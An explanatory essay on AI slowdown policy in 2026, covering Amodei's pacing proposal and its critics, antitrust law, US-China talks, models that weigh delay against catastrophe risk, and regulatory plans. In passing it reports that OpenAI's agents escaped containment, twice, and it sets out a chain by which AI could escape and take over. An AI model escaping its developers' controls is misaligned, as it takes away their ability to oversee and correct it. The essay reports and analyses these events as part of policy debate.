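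Some critics think any slowdown is too risky. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. David Sacks had made a similar objection in July, saying Amodei's plan for safety tests would handicap the United States against China.

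Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

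Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work would take. The lead over China may be long enough for six months of work, but if the work takes five years, a slowdown without China would use up the lead and leave most of the work undone. Amodei and Lifland both rely on judgment to estimate the time needed, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system.

### Who would set the pace

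Other critics object to the people proposing the slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller developer Cohere, opposes letting a few firms write the industry's rules, and Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that critics see the proposals as partly a way to keep smaller rivals out. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

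Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its form. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and a smaller rival's scores 80. If each developer may improve by at most 10% a year, next year's best scores are 110 and 88, and the rival can't catch up while the leader improves as fast as the rule allows. If instead nobody may go above 105 until evaluators approve, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. A ceiling therefore addresses much of the complaint that slowdowns protect incumbents, but it makes the problem with China worse, because Chinese developers can also catch up during the wait.

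Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei leads the company currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's most detailed criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is of the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines gives them power.

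Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for those jobs. If they earn the same and the money comes from Anthropic's backers, they are hardly independent. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

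In his September essay, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at the other frontier developers, so Karpf goes too far in describing Amodei's position as trust in self-regulation. But a legal requirement would not by itself settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Bank supervisors work for the regulator, whereas Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, a private research organisation.

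### Why safety is a weak defence in antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade.

1. Did the firms agree? Any company may slow down by itself, even because it has seen a rival do so.
2. What kind of agreement is it? Courts condemn some kinds without listening to excuses, including most agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.
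3. If the agreement is of another kind, does it do more harm than good to competition? Under this test, called the rule of reason, the people suing must first show substantial harm to competition. The firms can reply that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone. They can still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

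An agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like a limit on output, since buyers get less than competition would have given them. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's main carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. The carmakers allegedly agreed to delay a safety technology, while AI developers would be delaying capability for the sake of safety. That difference matters a great deal to the public, but it may not help the developers in court.

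In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether public safety justified an agreement to limit competition. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. The Court held that under the rule of reason, judges ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress answered that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

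Amodei's case for pacing is similar in structure to the engineers' argument, because he holds that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. A court could accept that claim and still rule against companies that agree to slow down.

Developers would do better to argue that cooperation improves competition. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so a shared test could help them compare products and give companies a reason to compete on safety. This is a reasonable defence of common testing, and perhaps of common safety standards, but it is much harder to justify a limit on how fast models may improve this way.

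### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They are paying users who want to represent others in a class action, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaching section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, a court order to stop the alleged conduct, and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

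Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which would let competitors make an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating, because they asked whether it was legal, and went ahead anyway.

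They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They have little need to, because the engineers' case established that an honest motive does not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition.

The plaintiffs' case still has weak points. Companies that publicly agree the industry should slow down have not clearly agreed with each other to do so. Anthropic made its promise about evaluators "unilaterally", and Altman's reply could be a separate decision to copy a rival. Lehane's remark is more damaging to the companies because it concerns joint work, but companies can work together on security without limiting anyone's training. The plaintiffs would also have to show what the companies agreed to delay and how the delay harmed subscribers. That is hard because the public statements specify no maximum speed and the plaintiffs sued less than a week after the essay appeared.

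Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the tripled award $720 million (the figures are invented). A company lawyer who sees a small chance of such an award may advise against all conversations with rivals, including harmless ones about security. The case had no reported ruling by early December 2026.

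### Ways to make cooperation lawful

Congress could pass a waiver. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bipartisan bill in July 2026 that, as Mills describes it, would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. OpenAI could then warn Anthropic about an attack without fear of a lawsuit, but the two could not agree to train more slowly. The bill would therefore cover the least controversial part of Amodei's plan. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government acts.

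Antitrust specialists are wary of a waiver too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts from across the political spectrum whether an agreement to slow new capabilities should have special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments specialists make than of how many hold each view.

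Several respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. A letter would reassure companies about the government, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so Buist's lawyers could still sue over an agreement that the department had reviewed and not challenged.

Developers could also work through a standards body, which brings companies, users and outside experts together to write technical rules. Courts usually judge such rules under the rule of reason, but companies can abuse the process. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a rival's plastic pipe, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to shield the steel pipe makers from antitrust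 liability, although they argued that steel was safer. An AI standards body would need voting rules that prevent the largest developers from packing the vote in the same way.

Direct regulation avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit on the pace of development has not made an agreement with its rivals. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law, even one that would hurt competition. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulating frontier models in advance, arguing that developers had already shown they lack the right incentives.

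| Route | Could it cover a limit on speed? | Would it stop a private lawsuit? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver from Congress | Yes, if broad enough | Yes, for the conduct it names | May also protect a cartel |
| Agency guidance or review letter | In theory | No | Agencies can change their minds |
| Standards body | Doubtful | No, but its rules are easier to defend | Large members may control it |
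| Direct regulation | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires | Officials must know what limit to set |

Guidance would probably be enough for shared testing and warnings about threats, and it is less likely than a waiver to protect a cartel. A real limit on speed needs a law. A law would also answer part of Karpf's objection, because elected officials would set the limit, although they would depend heavily on the companies for information about what to limit.

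### What had happened by December

The companies had carried out the first of Amodei's steps more fully than the second. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House accord of September encouraged other companies to take similar steps. OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators, called on 21 September for US-led international technical standards, and paused some of its own training after its agents escaped. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a pace, but the companies had not publicly agreed on one.

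In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits.

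Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some of the criticism came from people who want more caution. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Governments had made a small start on the third step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent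 said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow anyone's training or let either side check what the other is building. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and brakes that both sides could enforce. The hotline might carry such warnings, but the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as a warning sign and how each must respond.

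They would also have to agree on who ends up ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to win a mutual deal. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping American export controls on chips. The controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American developers more time to slow down even if China does not, and they give American negotiators something to trade. But if the United States refuses to relax them under any deal, China has less reason to sign.

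## How to weigh delay against risk when the cost is real

A slowdown gives up some of AI's benefits in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe. A short calculation shows how much the slowdown must reduce that chance to be worthwhile.

Call the value of the whole future 1, and suppose that a catastrophe would reduce it to zero. If developers go ahead at full speed, a catastrophe has probability p, so the expected value is 1 − p. If they delay, they lose a share d of the value but cut the probability by r, and the expected value becomes

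(1 − d)(1 − p + r).

Delay is the better choice when this is greater than 1 − p, which means

r > d(1 − p) / (1 − d).

If delay costs 1% of the future's value and the risk is 10%, r must be more than 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0091. Delay therefore pays if it cuts the risk by more than 0.91 percentage points, from 10% to below 9.09%. Other values of d and p give these break-even cuts, in percentage points:

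| Share of value lost to delay (d) | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1.00 (all of it) | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 5% | Impossible | 4.74 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Impossible | 10.00 (all of it) | 5.56 |

The required cut in risk rises almost in proportion to d. A higher p lowers it, because delay then postpones benefits that were less likely to arrive. p matters much more if delay removes a fixed fraction of the risk. When d is 1%, delay must remove 9.1% of a 10% risk but only about 1% of a 50% risk. If a catastrophe would destroy only half the future's value, the required cut roughly doubles.

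The share of benefits lost to delay, d, depends on how long the benefits would last and who would receive them. A one-year delay loses 1% of benefits spread evenly over 100 years, but 0.0001% of benefits spread evenly over a million years. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about whether to delay it.

### More wealth or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration.

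To weigh growth against the risk of death, Jones puts a price on a year of life. American estimates are about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% yearly risk of death is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. At a 2% yearly risk, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should not start.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should stop AI development when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the loss from a 1% risk of death then equals the gain from 10% growth. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists denote by γ (gamma).

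With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Wellbeing is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. Society stops the AI after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

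In the second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI and enjoys the results from then on. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| What AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

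Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a death rate of 1% brings the total discount rate to 2%. If AI halves the death rate, the total falls to 1.5%, and the future is worth 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33 times as much. Even without counting the extra wealth, that gain justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/1.33 = 25%.

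Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves them. The 91.2% figure is fragile because it depends on a total discount rate of only 0.05% a year, which makes a long-lived future enormously valuable.

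Jones leaves out the possibility that safety research lowers the risk while society waits, so his second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses that make AI safer and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, reported that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower all the acceptable risks.

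### Learning before a harm becomes permanent

Waiting can also reveal whether a danger is real. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. For example, schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

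In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Every year without one is good news. After t years, the chance that a disaster still lies ahead is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8),

which is 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. Society does best to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and to add others as the danger looks less likely. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

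If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them (a lower d).

The result holds only if a disaster would cost an industry more than the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how few industries adopt the technology. If people discover harms only by using a technology, they would learn more from trials in a few low-risk industries than from waiting. The mathematics also works only when growth is below the discount rate (4% in the example), so it can't cover the 10% growth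 that Jones considers.

The model concerns the use of a technology, so it is better evidence for caution about using AI in schools or power grids than for slower training of new AI models. It also shows why companies would adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, since they bear only part of the damage. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, found that in many scenarios holding companies liable for harm works better than restricting them in advance, though paying damages can't undo a permanent harm.

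### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a subject of serious study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did as people intended might prevent most of those deaths.

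Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years more. Launching it at once would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

If success added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

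These limits compare launching now with never launching, but people can also wait for a safer system. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch (m₀), about 0.07% die each year after a successful one (m₁), and safety work reduces the remaining risk at a steady rate s. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

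If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If safety work halves the risk each year, the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 3.4%, which takes 2.6 years from 20% and 3.9 years from 50%.

The break-even formula gives nearly the same answer. People now alive lose about 2.4% of their expected future if AI is delayed by a year, so at a risk of 20%, the delay must cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, or a tenth, to break even.

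A delay needs to reduce the risk far less to be worthwhile if future generations count. At a risk of 10%, a year's delay must cut the risk by 2.2 percentage points to benefit people now alive. If a million years of future people count equally, a cut of 0.00009 points is enough. A year's delay that cut the risk by one point would therefore be extremely worthwhile if those future people count, but not if only people now alive do.

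The tiny figure applies only if humanity faces no other dangers while it waits. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would end them, the required cut rises to about 0.09 percentage points. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed such dangers against the risk of launching and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

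Olle Häggström, who has written on AI risk for years, objects to Bostrom's omission of future generations, and also argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing but largely ignores what they want. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

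In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse an ethics that counts only living people, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He also says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

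Interests differ even among people alive today. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. Jones finds that poorer people have more reason to accept risk for the sake of growth. A majority vote could therefore impose a deadly risk on people who reject it, or a fatal delay on people who don't have time to wait.

Bostrom's more detailed models favour building superintelligence quickly and then pausing before wide use, often for months or a few years. He argues that researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study. He assumes safety work would remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year. The case for a late pause depends heavily on these rates, which nobody has measured.

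### Whether anyone can put a number on extinction

All these models need a probability of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation replied that such numbers have no empirical basis, because there is no record of past cases and no tested model that turns today's capabilities into a probability.

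Castro adds that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources. People must then fail to contain it, and it must overcome whatever obstacles remain. But a long chain doesn't guarantee a small probability. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%.

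He also compares the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists had good evidence against that, since cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. AI has no such safety record. OpenAI's escaped agents have shown that containment can fail outside a laboratory experiment, though this does not come close to showing that the whole chain of events will happen.

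Castro is right that nobody can calculate the probability from past frequencies. But governments still have to choose, and the break-even formula shows what a choice implies. If delay removes a fraction f of the risk, it pays when

p > d / (d + f(1 − d)).

Suppose a year's delay would reduce the future's value by 1% and the risk by a fifth. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%. Someone who accepts those two figures and opposes the delay is acting as if the risk were below 4.8%, even if they refuse to estimate it.

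This reply can't justify Hubinger's 10%, because a choice implies only that the risk is above or below a threshold. The formula also gives no clear answer to someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. And an opponent of delay may disagree about f instead of p.

Castro's other main argument is that slower progress might also slow safety work, which would lower f. More capable AI could give researchers better tools for finding software flaws, testing safeguards and understanding models. If a year's delay removed only 2% of the risk instead of 20%, the threshold in the example would rise from 4.8% to about 34%. The argument is weaker against a pause that lets researchers keep using the best existing models while nobody trains stronger ones.

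### How delay and safety work can backfire

Standing still has risks of its own. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay that takes its main idea from the writer Lewis Anslow, uses opposition to nuclear power as an example. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying reactors led to burning more coal. Stopping AI progress today would likewise leave existing models in use, with their disinformation and their effects on jobs. According to the essay, standing still is not always the more dangerous option, and people should compare the risks of stopping with those of continuing.

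Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips could keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

The formula can include such dangers. If advanced AI would supply half the future's value and a pause has a 5% chance of never ending, that chance adds 2.5 percentage points to d, the loss from delay. If d was 1% before, it is now 3.5%, and when the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the pause must cut that risk by 3.3 points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.9. Dangers that make a catastrophe more likely, such as a shift to careless developers, reduce r instead. If they are large enough, delay increases the total risk and can't be worthwhile, however small d is.

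Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work itself may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Someone who gives her chalk to improve her grip only helps her fall from higher up. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
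3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and causing damage is much easier than achieving near-perfect safety. Even a brief period in which danger outpaced safety could be disastrous.

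Suppose a failure is certain without a safety measure, and the measure either prevents it or delays it until it would be 100 times as bad. The measure then reduces expected harm only if it prevents the failure more than 99% of the time. If the delayed failure would be only twice as bad, preventing it just over half the time is enough. The argument is therefore strong only if the first premise is almost certain and the harm grows very quickly.

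The first premise is the weakest. OpenAI paused its training and tightened its controls after an incident that killed nobody, so developers can learn from failures far smaller than the ones in the argument. The second escape showed, however, that they may learn too little. The comparison also leaves out the good that AI would do before it failed. The argument gives no reason to oppose slower growth in capability, because AI would then probably be weaker when it first failed. The argument applies most to safeguards that make developers willing to build stronger systems sooner.

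### Which inputs matter and which can be measured

| Input | Effect on the answer | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost to delay | The required cut in risk rises almost in proportion | Today's death rates, and how quickly treatments developed with AI reach patients |
| Whose lives count | Can change the required cut more than ten-thousandfold | What people prefer, but not who ought to count |
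| Value of extra wealth | Moves the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9% in one of Jones's cases | How people trade money against risk at today's incomes |
| Risk without delay | A higher risk makes the same percentage reduction more valuable | Single steps, such as how often agents escape, but not the total |
| Share of risk that delay removes | Decides whether delay achieves the required cut | How quickly extra work reduces known failures |
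| Chance that delay backfires | Raises the required cut or makes delay harmful | Very little in advance |

The share of risk that delay removes should be measured more than it is, since Amodei's case for pacing depends on it. A developer could hold back a finished model for three months and count the serious faults its team finds each month. If the counts were 40, 10 and 2, a fourth month would probably add little safety, but if they were 40, 38 and 41, the team would have good reason to keep looking. The counts would not include faults that nobody knows how to look for, which may be the most dangerous ones.

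Test results are most useful if they can change the launch date. In one of Bostrom's models, developers launch when test results are good enough and otherwise keep working. This did better than the best fixed launch date in all eight scenarios he tried, but by less than 4%. The gain was small partly because he assumed that tests were infrequent and could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

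## What policies follow from the evidence

People who reject the tradeoff between safety and progress have supported opposing policies. Nelson wants AI to serve the public and doubts that it will do so by itself. a16z introduced a plan for light federal rules by complaining about "false choices." In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "Trust and innovation are not in conflict" at a White House meeting where six companies promised to regulate themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

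Each of these policies rests on predictions that could prove wrong, and its supporters could agree in advance on what would count as failure.

### Public money for public goals

Many different laws could follow from Nelson's view. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Regulation Versus AI Innovation* (2025), Virgilio Almeida and his co-authors call the conflict between regulation and innovation a "fake dichotomy" and want democratic regulation that gives citizens a role in shaping institutions that rely on algorithms.

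Public funding of research and computing is more specific and easier to evaluate. By July 2024, the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource had given more than 80 research teams access to computing and other resources. Their projects included work on deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

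Awarding computing time to researchers fits the claim that serving the public doesn't slow progress better than most policies do, because it helps researchers without restricting any company. Taxpayers still pay for it. The policy would fail if the projects would have gone ahead anyway, or if the awards were too small for studying models as large as the ones companies sell. Officials could test whether the awards make a difference by ranking the applicants and, a few years later, comparing the 20 lowest-ranked winners with the 20 teams just below them. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so any large difference in their later research would probably come from the award.

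### Cheap duties built on existing law

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026), law professor Maarten Herbosch criticises both the EU's AI Act and the American proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. He argues that the Act's drafters wrongly assumed that existing laws did not cover AI. A company can obey the Act and still lose a discrimination or liability case under older laws. If state laws were blocked, victims would find it just as hard to prove their cases, and courts would fill the gaps in the law differently in each state.

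Herbosch would instead require developers to record how they tested a system, how well it performed and what they did to improve it. Suppose an employer's hiring software rejects an applicant and she suspects bias. Discrimination law already protects her, but she may not know that the employer used software, and she can't show how it produced the decision. Illinois makes employers tell applicants when they use AI, and California makes them test such systems for bias and keep records. If both duties applied, she would know to challenge the software's decision, and a court could examine the records.

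Herbosch calls his approach a "Pareto principle", after the observation that a small share of causes often produces most of an effect. This differs from a Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. Herbosch rejects the idea that effective regulation requires a tradeoff, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that good design can provide a lot of protection with only a small tradeoff.

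Even the low cost is uncertain, because Herbosch mostly asserts it without measuring it. Written procedures can be expensive. They make up most of the quality management system, which accounts for most of the AI Act's cost to a small firm in the highest estimates. Records also prevent nothing unless somebody uses them. After a few years, researchers could count the cases in which records changed the outcome and compare that number with the hours firms spent keeping them. The policy will have failed if no court, regulator or engineer ever consults the records.

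Eguiluz and colleagues prefer supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes. Herbosch replies that a sandbox helps less if strict requirements still apply when the product leaves it.

### Tests that can stop a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei accepts that every new technology presents "a dilemma between innovation and safety". His proposal therefore rests on the view that protection is worth some loss of progress.

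He had earlier supported only transparency laws, because he thought nobody knew enough to write stricter ones. Anthropic's own safety policy had taught him that requirements which matter little can end up taking 95% of the effort while the list misses some of the largest risks. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He took aviation as his guide:

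- An independent evaluator would test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk of one of these kinds.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

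Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply the duties to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework leaves open how much power the government should have. One option is to require officials to go to court before stopping a release. Another is to let them act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on their own assessment.

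OpenAI had published a different plan eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including the institutions that would assess models, did not yet exist. Anthropic's plan has the same problem. It would give developers six months after a law passes to engage an evaluator, though Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature field of evaluators.

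Amodei wants lighter rules for the products AI helps create. Drug approval typically takes seven or eight years, and he fears that a flood of good new drugs would overwhelm the process. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would let a computer simulation replace an animal test or part of a clinical trial. He sees too little regulation in one area and possibly too much in another, so his position does not fit a general argument for or against regulation.

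Aviation also shows how this proposal could fail, since the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A developer might look for the most lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

The government could check evaluators by giving them 20 models it knows are dangerous, mixed with 20 harmless ones. An evaluator that catches only 12 of the dangerous models would miss 40% of similar dangers in real use. One that flags 10 of the harmless models would block half of the safe releases. Without such a check, a year with no disasters could mean either that the tests work or that no dangerous model came along.

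### Companies that police themselves

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
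2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

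The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, but Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

Huang's defence was that "Safety is how trust is earned". If he is right, companies will protect the public because doing so helps them sell products, and laws will add little protection. The robotaxi market gives his view some support, but a model can misbehave on a developer's own computers without any customer or regulator noticing.

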